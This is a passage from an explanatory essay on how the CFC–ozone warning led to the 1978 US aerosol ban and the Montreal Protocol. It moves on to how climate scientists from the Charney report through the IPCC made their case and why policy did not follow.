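He was right that "safe" was an untested claim, but his own hypothesis had more support than the industry's. It was backed by a mechanism, laboratory chemistry and measurements of CFCs in the stratosphere. The industry's main alternative was that volcanoes supplied more chlorine than CFCs did. The task force found that natural sources would significantly change the calculations only if they supplied at least ten times the amount of chlorine already in the air as carbon tetrachloride, a solvent. Nobody had found a source that large.

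DuPont took a less absolute position than the industry group. In a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, the company promised to stop making any CFC if "reputable evidence" showed that it endangered health by depleting ozone. It also said that no experimental evidence yet showed such a loss, and that no significant effect would occur during the three years needed for research.

DuPont thus accepted that harm to the ozone layer would be a reason to stop, but it left the burden of proof on its critics and reserved the right to decide when they had met it. It did not say what evidence would count as reputable. If it meant a measured fall in ozone, critics could not have met the standard for years, however strong the chemical evidence became. Schummer thinks the argument over credible evidence was certainly meant to gain time. DuPont did not promise to phase out CFCs until 1988, after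 NASA had reported measured losses.

To its credit, the industry funded research. Nineteen manufacturers planned to spend between $3.75 million and $5 million over three years, partly on instruments to measure chlorine in the stratosphere, and those measurements could have proved the manufacturers wrong. The federal research programme was spending roughly three times as much in a single year.

The industry's claims about the cost of restrictions received much less scrutiny than Rowland's chemistry. Late in 1974 a DuPont spokesman warned of massive disruption to an $8 billion industry with about 200,000 workers. By the middle of 1975 a DuPont executive gave the same value for the industry but put the number of jobs at about 1 million. Only about 4,000 of those workers made CFCs. Many of the rest worked in refrigeration and air conditioning, and the task force thought that likely restrictions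 would hardly affect people who sold such equipment. The action threshold rises with the cost of a precaution, so exaggerating the cost can distort a decision as much as exaggerating the danger.

### What the warning cost Rowland

Some of the industry's response targeted Rowland personally. In August 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB, the Soviet security service, was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times, industry officials often followed Rowland to his talks and press conferences, where some asked hostile questions. Organisers of professional meetings sometimes invited him to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitation. Senator Bumpers recalled that the industry tried to make Rowland look like an oddball.

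The National Academy of Sciences elected Rowland a member in 1978, he kept his federal research grants, and he and Molina shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with another atmospheric chemist, Paul Crutzen. But after 1978 governments and companies rarely asked him to join their panels on the threat to ozone that he had helped identify. A senior EPA official said that the agency came under pressure to keep him out of meetings or to invite an industry scientist to counter him. In 1988 a television reporter dropped him from a discussion of ozone after a DuPont manager complained that the panel was unbalanced.

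Kevin Fay, who ran a lobby for companies that made and used CFCs, asked whether advocacy had coloured Rowland's scientific judgement. Rowland had called for a ban from early on, and a consultant on an industry panel described him as sarcastic and impatient with people who disagreed. Those were reasons to have other people check his calculations, and several groups did so within a year. After that, his opinions about spray cans were no longer a reason to doubt the chemistry. There was a reasonable case for leaving Molina and Rowland off the first committees that assessed their theory, but it did not justify excluding Rowland from discussions for a decade. Other scientists could see how the industry treated him, and some may have decided it was safer to keep a worrying result to themselves.

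### The task force changes the default

The task force's June 1975 report took a position between NRDC's demand for an immediate ban and the industry's demand for conclusive proof. It concluded that releases of CFC-11 and CFC-12 were a "legitimate cause for concern" and would have to end unless new evidence removed that concern. It suggested January 1978, about two and a half years later, as a reasonable date for restrictions. The proposed restrictions would still let owners refill existing refrigerators and air conditioners, and let manufacturers use the gases in closed systems that recycled them.

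Under this plan, CFC makers would face restrictions if no new evidence emerged. But agencies would still have to wait for the National Academy of Sciences before drafting rules. Schulz saw no point in waiting, because the Academy's study, like the task force's, would review existing research and collect no new measurements. He suspected the wait was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act at once and others that wanted concrete proof of harm.

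The task force argued for acting early because the harm would be delayed, and much of it would already be unavoidable by the time anyone could measure it. It added that public concern is a poor guide to a danger whose effects nobody can see yet.

The task force concluded that once there was "reasonable assurance" that the predicted effects would occur, officials should treat them as if they were happening now. This departs from the usual practice of economists, who give less weight to future harm. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 of harm in 40 years counts as only about $14 today, while under the task force's rule it would count as the full $100.

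The task force also described a standard of proof but did not quantify it. It warned against reacting to "relatively unsupported hypotheses", but said it might be necessary to act on a well-founded theory confirmed by reasonable experimental evidence. This standard did not require an observed loss of ozone, so Molina and Rowland's theory could meet it in 1975.

A fair plan of this kind must give the makers a realistic chance of producing the evidence they need. The task force named two discoveries that could undermine the theory: very large natural sources of chlorine, or an unknown process that removed chlorine from the stratosphere. Its first research priority was to measure chlorine atoms and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, which was a much better test than watching ozone. If the theory was right, chlorine monoxide had to be present, so a careful search that found none would have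 been strong evidence against the theory. Scientists found chlorine monoxide there within a few years.

The task force estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 2,100 to 15,000 more cases of skin cancer a year among light-skinned Americans, with a middle estimate of 6,000. At the middle estimate, a 7% loss would add about 42,000 cases a year to the existing 300,000. The increase could be higher, because the task force expected larger losses to have a disproportionately large effect. About 1% of such cases were fatal.

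Banning most CFC spray cans would cut releases substantially at fairly low cost. About half of the CFCs made in the United States went into aerosols, and more than 90% of those were for personal products such as deodorants and hair sprays, for which people could already buy alternatives. Refrigeration used another 28%, and the industry knew of no suitable substitute for most of that. Much weaker evidence of harm could therefore justify banning spray cans than banning refrigerants.

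### Would the courts accept a prediction?

An agency that banned a product had to be able to defend the ban in court, and in 1975 that looked difficult. The EPA had ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol because several studies suggested that lead from exhaust endangered people in cities. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, challenged the rules in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, and in January 1975 a panel of federal appeals judges in Washington struck them down. The majority held that the only convincing proof of potential harm is "what has occurred in the past". No restriction on CFCs could have survived that standard, because the harm had not occurred yet.

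The court later withdrew that opinion and reheard the case before all its judges, and in March 1976 it upheld the lead rules. The Clean Air Act then allowed the EPA to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, held that to endanger people is to put them at risk, so the agency did not have to wait until someone was hurt. The agency could also base its conclusion on several inconclusive studies taken together. Wright added that a small risk of a great harm can be as dangerous as a large risk of a lesser one, which is the reasoning behind an action threshold that falls as the possible loss grows.

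The burden of proof stayed with the EPA, since it still had to justify its rules with evidence. But the judges changed the standard it had to meet from proof of past harm to reasonable evidence of risk.

Judges who deferred to an agency did not necessarily help those who gave warnings. Schulz compared two earlier cases about workers' health, in which judges upheld a decision to end almost all exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas that causes cancer, and a decision to move slowly on asbestos. He warned that the same deference would protect an agency that refused to restrict CFCs. The final Ethyl ruling therefore made it easier for regulators to act on a prediction but did not require them to.

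### The Academy advises waiting, and the agencies act

The National Academy of Sciences published its study in September 1976. According to Resources, the Academy's committee largely agreed with Molina and Rowland. If releases continued at the 1973 rate, the committee expected an eventual ozone loss of between 2 and 20%, with 7% as the best estimate. The loss would be slow, reaching 3.5% after 50 years. The committee said that some regulation was "almost certain to be necessary" eventually, but that a two-year delay would do little harm and would allow better measurements.

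The committee had calculated that delaying a halving of the world's CFC use from 1977 to 1979 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1%. It thought this might mean fewer than five extra deaths a year after more than a century.

These figures partly support DuPont's advertisement, which said that little would happen during three years of research. But gas released in those years would do most of its damage later, so it was more useful to ask how much ozone loss the delay would add at any future date. The Academy calculated this and found it small.

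Even so, the fact that waiting would do little harm is not enough reason to wait when research is unlikely to change the decision, and the Academy already thought regulation would almost certainly be needed. Better measurements could show how strict the rules should be and how soon they should apply to refrigerators, but were much less likely to show that CFCs in deodorants were worth keeping.

The best argument for delaying restrictions was that the substitutes for CFCs had drawbacks. Hydrocarbon propellants are cheaper but highly flammable, and pump sprays cannot easily produce as fine a mist. With two more years, companies might have improved these substitutes, but they would have that time anyway while agencies wrote the rules, and a firm date would give them a stronger reason to use it.

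Within weeks of the Academy's report, federal agencies began announcing restrictions. The FDA proposed to ban CFCs in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants. The EPA said it would phase out the non-essential uses under its control, which were mainly pesticides. In November 1976 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had refused to act 16 months earlier, granted an NRDC petition to ban CFCs in products such as household cleaners.

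### New laws and the 1978 ban

Those three agencies could regulate most spray cans, but no federal agency had authority over car air conditioning, industrial refrigeration or foam production. The task force had urged Congress to grant that authority, and the Toxic Substances Control Act became law in October 1976. Schulz had described an earlier proposal that would have required companies to prove new chemicals safe before selling them. The act that passed required companies to notify the EPA about new chemicals, but the agency generally had to find an unreasonable risk before it could restrict one.

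In August 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and wrote the approach of the Ethyl ruling into it. The EPA could now control fuel additives whose emissions contributed to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health or welfare. A new part of the act used similar words for the ozone layer. The EPA had to propose regulations if its head judged that a substance might reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere, and that this effect might reasonably be anticipated to endanger people. A prediction could therefore be enough to require the agency to act, when previously it had only been permitted to.

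The EPA issued its part of the aerosol ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the FDA used its existing powers over food, drugs and cosmetics, so the 1977 wording was not the ban's legal basis. The agencies issued their final rules in 1978, and the ban on non-essential aerosols took effect that December, a little over four years after the Atlantic City press conference. Some essential products, such as certain medical inhalers, were exempt.

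The disputed period of research passed before the ban took full effect. The task force had suggested January 1978, DuPont's three years ended in June, and the Academy's two years ended in September. If the agencies had waited until then to start writing rules, and had taken as long to write them as they actually did, the ban would have come near the end of 1980. The disagreement was more about what should happen if nobody had measured a loss of ozone by the end of the research period than about how long that period should be. DuPont's pledge would have allowed production to continue in that case, whereas the agencies' rules required most spray cans to stop using CFCs but let refrigeration, foam and solvents go on using them.

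## What persuaded governments to agree a worldwide phase-out of CFCs?

The American ban on CFC spray cans reduced the problem only for a time. Canada, Sweden, Denmark and Norway soon imposed similar bans. The European Economic Community also agreed not to increase production of the two main CFCs, according to a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) background paper for the treaty's drafters. But manufacturers made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting other uses, such as electronics. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, reports that world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals stayed level from 1975 to 1984 and then rose quickly.

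In September 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC production, while scientists were still arguing about what was destroying ozone over Antarctica. They agreed to end production only after that argument was largely over. The two decisions may have different explanations.

### The estimates rise, then fall

The National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC releases continued.

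| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

Other governments had doubts even when the estimate was at its highest. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that a British government study described the significance of such figures as doubtful because scientists understood ozone loss so poorly. The European Commission (1980) cited a British report to suggest that carbon dioxide and chemical fertilisers would offset an appreciable part of the damage from CFCs.

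American scientists also began to include such effects. Rowland and Molina (2001) recall in *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* that early calculations changed only the amount of CFCs in the air, although carbon dioxide and methane were also increasing. In some newer models, ozone even increased in the lower atmosphere. When the 1984 estimate came out, The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered* described a "successive downgrading" of the danger.

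That June, Rowland and his colleague Haruo Sato presented a laboratory result suggesting that ozone loss could be much greater than the Academy had estimated. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate hold chlorine in forms that do not attack ozone, but Sato found that the two compounds reacted with each other within a second, releasing chlorine in a form that could. Adding this reaction to a model raised the eventual ozone loss from 4% to 32%. Nobody had evidence that the reaction happened in the stratosphere, so the higher figure was not yet a forecast. But the result showed that the Academy's range of 2 to 4% covered only the chemistry that modellers had thought to include.

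### What the lack of measured loss could show

Manufacturers pointed out that nobody had detected any ozone loss. In October 1981 an industry paper for UNEP's ozone committee compared three statistical analyses of measurements from 1970 to 1979, one of them by DuPont. Their best estimates were increases of 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.7%, though every margin of error included no change.

The same paper described calculations in which CFCs, carbon dioxide and aircraft together had no significant effect on ozone until after 2000. If those calculations were right, the lack of a measured loss by 1979 was almost no evidence of how much ozone would eventually be lost.

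### Vienna, the hole and Montreal

UNEP called for an international convention in 1981. Japan and several western European countries had recently built CFC plants and, as Schummer reports, objected strongly to radical measures. The treaty that governments signed in 1985 set up a framework for research and left any limits to later agreements, called protocols.

| Date | Event | What scientists knew about the hole |
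|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which contains no limits on CFCs | The British team had not yet published its measurements |
| May 1985 | Joseph Farman and his British colleagues publish the ozone loss over Antarctica | They suspected CFCs but had not shown the cause |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, which halves CFC production | Evidence pointed to chlorine, but the decisive flights were still under way |
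| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel announces its findings | Chlorine compounds, especially CFCs, were the cause |
| Ten days later | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs | The same |

Farman's team had measured ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since 1957, and in the early 1980s they noticed that it was falling sharply each spring. They at first suspected their instruments, partly because a NASA satellite was measuring ozone over the whole planet and they had heard of nothing unusual. The satellite had recorded the loss, but NASA had programmed its computers to set aside very low readings as possible errors to be checked. After Farman published, NASA's scientists looked at the data again and found that the loss covered the entire continent. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives the lowest reading over Antarctica as 194 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone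 overhead, in 1979 and 124 in 1985.

### How the expeditions tested the explanations

Meteorologists tended to blame the weather for the ozone hole, and chemists tended to blame chlorine. Measuring chlorine monoxide in the hole could help decide between them, because scientists should find plenty of it if chlorine was destroying the ozone, but had no particular reason to expect much if winds had simply brought in air containing little ozone.

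In 1986 the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica. Two of its members, Robert de Zafra and Philip Solomon (no relation), detected chlorine monoxide from the ground, but they had to take their data home to calculate the gas's altitude. Molina thinks the result received less public attention than it deserved. The argument was still going on in May 1987, when the *Atlantic Monthly* quoted a critic who said that the scientists blaming CFCs had made "a very serious mistake".

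A second ground expedition went south in 1987, along with the ER-2, a research aircraft that could fly into the ozone hole. The single-engine plane carried only a pilot and flew about 3,000 miles from southern Chile over Antarctica and back, with nowhere else to land. On the first two flights, the instrument that measured chlorine monoxide stopped working when the air reached about −85°C. The team traced the fault to a microscopic defect in a solder joint and replaced the connector.

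On 23 August the repaired instrument measured high levels of chlorine monoxide over Antarctica, but ozone had hardly changed. On 16 September it measured high levels again, and by then two-thirds of the ozone was gone. Governments adopted the Protocol in Montreal the same day, so this result cannot have influenced its text.

The August flight showed that the chlorine monoxide was already there before the ozone fell, and that the loss followed as sunlight returned. Anyone who blamed the weather would have had to treat that sequence as a coincidence. A single flight that found a lot of chlorine monoxide and little ozone would have been weaker evidence, since unusual air might have contained both. The August flight provided something close to a control group, which researchers of global dangers normally lack.

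Laboratory chemistry also explained why the damage was so fast. Molina and Rowland's original cycle could not have caused the hole, because it needs single oxygen atoms. These are scarce over Antarctica in early spring, when the sun is too low for much short-wave ultraviolet light to get through. Their 1974 paper had knowingly left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, because nobody knew enough about them. In winter, strong winds isolate the air over Antarctica, which becomes so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two compounds that Sato had studied react:

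HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

In spring, visible light splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide (ClO), as in the 1974 prediction. Chlorine monoxide molecules then combine in pairs, and light breaks the pairs apart:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2Cl + O₂

The freed chlorine can react with more ozone, and the process doesn't require single oxygen atoms. Molina's laboratory demonstrated the role of Cl₂O₂ and found that the reactions would take a few weeks to destroy the ozone, which matched the interval between the flights.

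### DuPont accepts a limit, then a phase-out

In June 1986 Robert Orfeo, who represented CFC manufacturers, told a Senate hearing that more regulation was unjustified. Three months later Joseph Glas, the head of DuPont's CFC division, issued a statement supporting a worldwide limit on emissions. DuPont still held that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and still cited 20 years of measurements showing no persistent change in global ozone.

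In 1975 the company had asked for three years to study the question, but it now expected some answers to take decades. Meanwhile world CFC production had returned to its mid-1970s level. All the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to between three and five times their current level, and emissions that grow by 3% a year triple in about 37 years. Waiting had therefore become less likely to settle the matter and more harmful if the danger was real.

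DuPont had previously treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait, but now it called a limit prudent because scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. That reasoning shifts part of the burden of proof to anyone who wants to expand production. DuPont did not apply it to the CFCs it was already making.

The company gave up existing production after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Robert Watson of NASA had organised the panel in late 1986, and up to 125 scientists worked on it. Besides attributing the hole to chlorine compounds, they found that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere in winter. Statisticians had searched for a loss for 11 years and missed this one because they assumed it would be the same in every season. Neil Harris, one of Rowland's students, compared each calendar month separately in the long record from Arosa in Switzerland and found less ozone in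 the winters after 1970. The panel then compared two 11-year periods at other stations, and every station north of 30 degrees with a long enough record showed less winter ozone in the later period.

The earlier searches had therefore been less likely to detect a real ozone loss than the industry's argument assumed. "We've found more than the smoking gun," panel member John Gille said. "We've found the corpse." DuPont did not act on its 1975 promise to stop making CFCs until 13 years later, and it needed a measured loss to do so.

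Governments then strengthened the Protocol in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, where industrial countries agreed to stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995. Developing countries could continue limited production for longer.

### Four explanations of the agreement

In March 1985 governments would agree to little more than research, but 30 months later they agreed to halve CFC production. Any explanation has to account for this change, so conditions that already existed in 1980 cannot be enough by themselves, though they may help explain why agreement was possible at all.

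In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas gives much of the credit to an "epistemic community", an international network of scientists and officials who agreed about the cause of the problem and wanted similar policies. In his account, they influenced the US government and DuPont, whose new positions then changed the choices facing everyone else. An episode in Britain fits this account well. In about 1989 Watson attended a meeting where the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, learned that the damage would last a century or more. "Time is not on our side," she said. Rowland thinks that British policy changed that night. But the meeting took place after Montreal, and many of the same experts had been giving similar warnings for a decade before Vienna. The network probably explains how evidence reached decision-makers better than why they acted in 1987.

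Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), puts more weight on authoritative joint assessments. When governments relied on separate scientific reports, each could quote the one that suited it, as the European Commission did in 1980. From the mid-1980s, international assessments replaced the American series and gave negotiators a common account. DuPont's statement that *all* the models showed serious ozone loss if emissions grew rapidly is good evidence for Parson's view, because agreement on that point had become hard to dispute. However, the finding supports freezing emissions better than halving them, since DuPont accepted it and still thought current emissions posed no immediate hazard.

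Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the framing of the evidence mattered as much as the evidence itself. Officials who interpreted the science for negotiators directed attention to the chlorine building up in the atmosphere instead of to disputed forecasts of ozone loss, which made a large cut look sensible. CFCs stay in the air for 40 to 150 years, so even steady emissions would keep raising chlorine levels for decades. Litfin also thinks the Antarctic ozone hole made precaution more persuasive, although the negotiators' models did not include it. The word "hole" probably helped by suggesting a place with no ozone, although NASA explains that it is a metaphor for an area with less than 220 Dobson units and that no place is empty of ozone.

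Some attempts at framing failed. Donald Hodel, the US Secretary of the Interior, suggested that people might protect themselves with sunglasses, and cartoonists responded by drawing elephants and zebras wearing them. It is difficult to test how much framing contributed, because nobody can rerun the negotiations in different words. The chlorine argument was also a good one, and negotiators may have accepted it for that reason alone.

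The remaining explanation is commercial. DuPont announced in 1980 that substitutes existed for some uses, and in 1986 it estimated that companies could introduce them in volume within about five years if they had an incentive, which it complained neither the market nor regulation had provided. A treaty would create that incentive and also bind foreign competitors. DuPont also had reason to fear a rule that applied only in the United States, because the EPA already had a duty to act on predicted harm to the ozone layer.

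Industry interests help explain why DuPont preferred a treaty to national rules, and why the cost of agreement was bearable. They explain the timing less well, because the company had known about possible substitutes for six years. Although the existence of these substitutes made regulation possible, most were not ready to sell in 1987, and regulation was just as important in bringing them to market.

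In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), Solomon gives the most credit to consumers, whose rejection of spray cans destroyed much of the American market and pushed companies to look for alternatives. She says the ozone hole, which nobody had predicted, then persuaded many countries that they had to restrict every use of CFCs. She adds that only about 15 companies made CFCs, that the gases were at most 2% of DuPont's business, and that the same companies expected to sell the replacements. In her view, people solve environmental problems when the danger feels personal, they can perceive it, and practical solutions exist.

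Her emphasis on consumers fits the 1970s better than the 1980s. Shoppers could choose a roll-on deodorant, but they could not easily choose a refrigerator without CFCs, and CFC production recovered even as they avoided spray cans. Her account of the ozone hole fits the timing much better. Between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, governments learned about the hole, the international assessment appeared, CFC production grew, and DuPont dropped its opposition to a limit. These changes influenced one another, so no one can say exactly how much each contributed. The full phase-out is easier to explain, because by then scientists had measured the ozone loss and demonstrated its cause.

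### Is the ozone layer recovering?

An international panel assesses the ozone layer every four years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) provides the executive summary of the latest assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. The last complete assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. That assessment also found that chlorine in the lower atmosphere had fallen by 11.5% since its peak in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone layer is slowly healing, with the hole to be mended* (2023). Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

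The size of the ozone hole in any one year is poor evidence of recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but an unusually strong ring of polar winds made the 2026 hole the largest in a decade. NASA ozone scientist Paul Newman, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. NASA researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, a little later than the 2022 assessment projected.

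To account for this variation, Wang, Solomon and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (*Nature*, 2025), used models to work out the heights and months in which ozone should increase if the decline in these chemicals was the cause. They compared this pattern with satellite measurements and with the patterns that natural variation produces, and concluded with 95% confidence that the decline in ozone-depleting chemicals was the main cause of the recovery. This is stronger evidence than a few small holes, because a run of mild polar winters would be unlikely to produce the same pattern.

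The treaty still needs policing. Schummer cites research published in 2018 that found new CFC-11 emissions from eastern Asia since 2012, in apparent breach of the Protocol.

### What does the case prove?

Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, and scientists later measured a loss about 40 kilometres up, where the two had predicted it. Northern middle latitudes lost about 2% of their stratospheric ozone per decade between 1970 and 1991. But their model did not predict that the worst damage would occur much lower down, over Antarctica, because it left out the reactions responsible. A government that demanded an accurate model before acting would have had to wait until the ozone hole appeared.

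In 1984 the Academy lowered its estimate of ozone loss to between 2 and 4%, when the lowest reading over Antarctica had already fallen by a fifth since 1979. This shows that a published range can leave out the most important possibility. But scientists had also predicted that global ozone would fall faster than it did, so the case does not show that they always underestimate danger.

A small chance that a model has left something out can matter more than the model's best estimate. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the ozone loss, so that a certain loss of 3% counts as 9 units of harm. If there is a 90% chance of that loss and a 10% chance of a 32% loss, the figure from the model that included Sato's reaction, the expected harm is about 110 units, and about 102 of them come from the less likely case.

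Schummer considers the Protocol an example of the precautionary principle, under which he thinks those who deny a hazard bear the burden of proof. Governments acted before anyone had confirmed a global loss, but they did not require manufacturers to prove CFCs safe. They listed particular chemicals and restricted them because of the evidence against them. The burden stayed largely with those who wanted limits, and the standard of proof rose with the severity of the measure. A plausible theory was enough for a research treaty, while stronger evidence preceded the 50% cut and the complete ban.

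One successful warning is weak evidence of how often warnings are right, since people remember this case because the danger was real. Governments also had unusual advantages. CFCs were made by a few companies that could profit from the replacements, unlike the fossil fuels behind climate change. Governments were also lucky that the first severe ozone loss appeared over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives and British scientists had been measuring ozone for nearly 30 years.

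## How did climate scientists make their case, and why did it not settle policy?

The physical case against carbon dioxide is much older than the case against CFCs. Scientists had found by 1860 that the gas absorbs heat, and in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide increased. By the late 1970s nobody seriously doubted that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air was rising. Governments wanted to know how much warming to expect and how sure scientists were.

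### The Charney report

In July 1979 nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The White House science office had asked for an independent check on earlier studies. The group took up the narrow question of how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled.

The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C either way. The better computer models of the time gave between 2 and 3.5°C. The study group chose a wider range than the models gave, and it did not say how likely the true figure was to fall within it.

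Carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiating from the ground, which warms the lower atmosphere. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which absorbs even more heat. Some effects, such as an increase in low cloud, reduce the warming. The group looked hard for one strong enough to make the warming negligible but found none. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

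The group's finding about the oceans mattered more for the burden of proof. Modellers had assumed that within a decade or so the air would come into balance with the top 70 metres or so of water. Charney's group thought that deeper water could also absorb heat, which would delay the warming by decades without preventing it. People might therefore see no clear sign until a large change was inevitable. In the report's foreword, the group's supervising board warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

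The report left out most of what a government needs to make a decision. The group took the rise in carbon dioxide as given, said that nobody could yet predict regional changes, and did not estimate damage or the cost of burning less fuel. A minister who accepted all its findings still would not know whether a coal tax was worthwhile.

### What Hansen's 99% referred to

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect had arrived. The "99 percent" figure he gave became one of the best-known numbers in climate science, though people have often misreported it.

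In his statement in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) compared recent temperatures with the average for 1950 to 1980. The world had warmed by about 0.4°C. He put the probability of a chance warming that large at about 1%, and so concluded with 99% confidence that the warming was a real trend. He separately attributed the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence", but gave no number for that claim.

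The Associated Press combined the two claims and told readers there was only a 1% chance he was wrong to blame man-made gases. Even *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, describes him as 99% sure that human-caused warming was already visible. Others thought he had blamed the drought on global warming, a misunderstanding criticized in a National Academies chapter. But he had told the senators that nobody could blame a specific drought on it.

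Hansen also moved a little too quickly from 1% to 99%. The 1% is the chance that natural variation alone would produce so much warming, which differs from the chance that natural variation caused the observed warming. If greenhouse warming had a 50% chance of producing a rise that large by 1988, the observed rise would be 50 times as likely with greenhouse warming as without it. By Bayes' theorem, a senator who had thought greenhouse warming 50% likely should then have moved to about 98%, and one who had started at 10% to about 85%.

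He relied on other evidence to argue what had caused the warming. It was about as large as his models predicted. As they also predicted, the stratosphere seemed to be cooling while the ground warmed, and winters were warming more than summers. He admitted that this pattern was "at best just beginning to emerge", and many of his colleagues thought he had spoken too soon. RealClimate later judged that he was right and that the warming could by then be distinguished from natural variation. His critics could reasonably have wanted more evidence before a scientist announced a detection, but a Senate committee did not need 99% confidence to start work on a policy.

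The testimony got attention. Grist reports that in surveys over the following months, 68% of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981, and that members of Congress had introduced 32 climate bills by the end of the year. But Congress did not pass a limit on carbon dioxide.

### Why governments approve the science line by line

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC later in 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports, which run to thousands of pages, and review one another's drafts. Government delegates then meet the lead authors for several days and must agree on every sentence of the short summary for policymakers. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

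A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few activists. Oil exporters have approved these summaries too, so the conclusions are unlikely to exaggerate the danger. In Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that people were affecting the climate. Those at the meeting argued at length over which adjective to use before agreeing to call the human influence "discernible".

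Under this procedure, a delegate who cannot change a finding can sometimes get it removed. In 2014, the draft of one summary sorted countries' emissions by income, but governments cut that material because it might have affected negotiations over who should pay. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the findings in a summary than to assume it is complete.

Political approval also gives critics something to attack. After the Madrid meeting, the authors revised the chapter supporting the "discernible" sentence in response to comments from reviewers and delegates. The physicist Frederick Seitz then accused them in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. The IPCC replied that its rules allowed the changes, and the authors said the conclusions were the same. But a reader who knew only that officials had been at the meeting might well have found the accusation plausible.

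### More certainty, and what governments did

| IPCC report | Statement about human influence | Stated probability | Decisions at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming fits the models but could be natural; a clear detection is unlikely for a decade or more | None | 1992: governments sign the UN climate convention, which sets no binding limits on emissions |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence | None | 1997: the Kyoto Protocol sets binding limits for industrial countries |
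| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Likely (above 66%) | 2001: the United States rejects Kyoto; 2005: the European Union starts trading emission permits |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely (above 90%) | 2009: the Copenhagen summit ends without a binding treaty |
| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | Extremely likely (above 95%) | 2015: under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target |
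| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the air, oceans and land | "Unequivocal", with no number | 2021: governments in Glasgow agree to "phase down" some coal power |

The last row and the 95% row give the panel's confidence in different claims. In 2013 the panel claimed that people had caused most of the warming, while in 2021 it claimed only that they had caused some, which is easier to be sure of. The 2021 report estimates the amount separately and attributes practically all the warming since the late 19th century to people.

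Policy did not follow the IPCC's growing confidence that humans were changing the climate. Governments signed the climate convention, with its precautionary clause, before the IPCC had detected a human effect. The United States rejected Kyoto the same year the panel first called human causation likely. Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly 60% between 1990 and 2021.

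By 2001, the probability that people were warming the planet was above almost any threshold a government could defend for taking action. More certainty about the cause could not settle how much damage warming would do, how much of it a policy would prevent, or what the policy would cost.

### How the demand for proof moved

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow a small group of American physicists who disputed one environmental danger after another. One of them, Seitz, had earlier run a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. Another, William Nierenberg, had sat on the board that set up Charney's group. A tobacco executive had written in 1969 that "doubt is our product", and Oreskes and Conway argue that the physicists used the same method of spreading doubt about acid rain, ozone loss and climate change.

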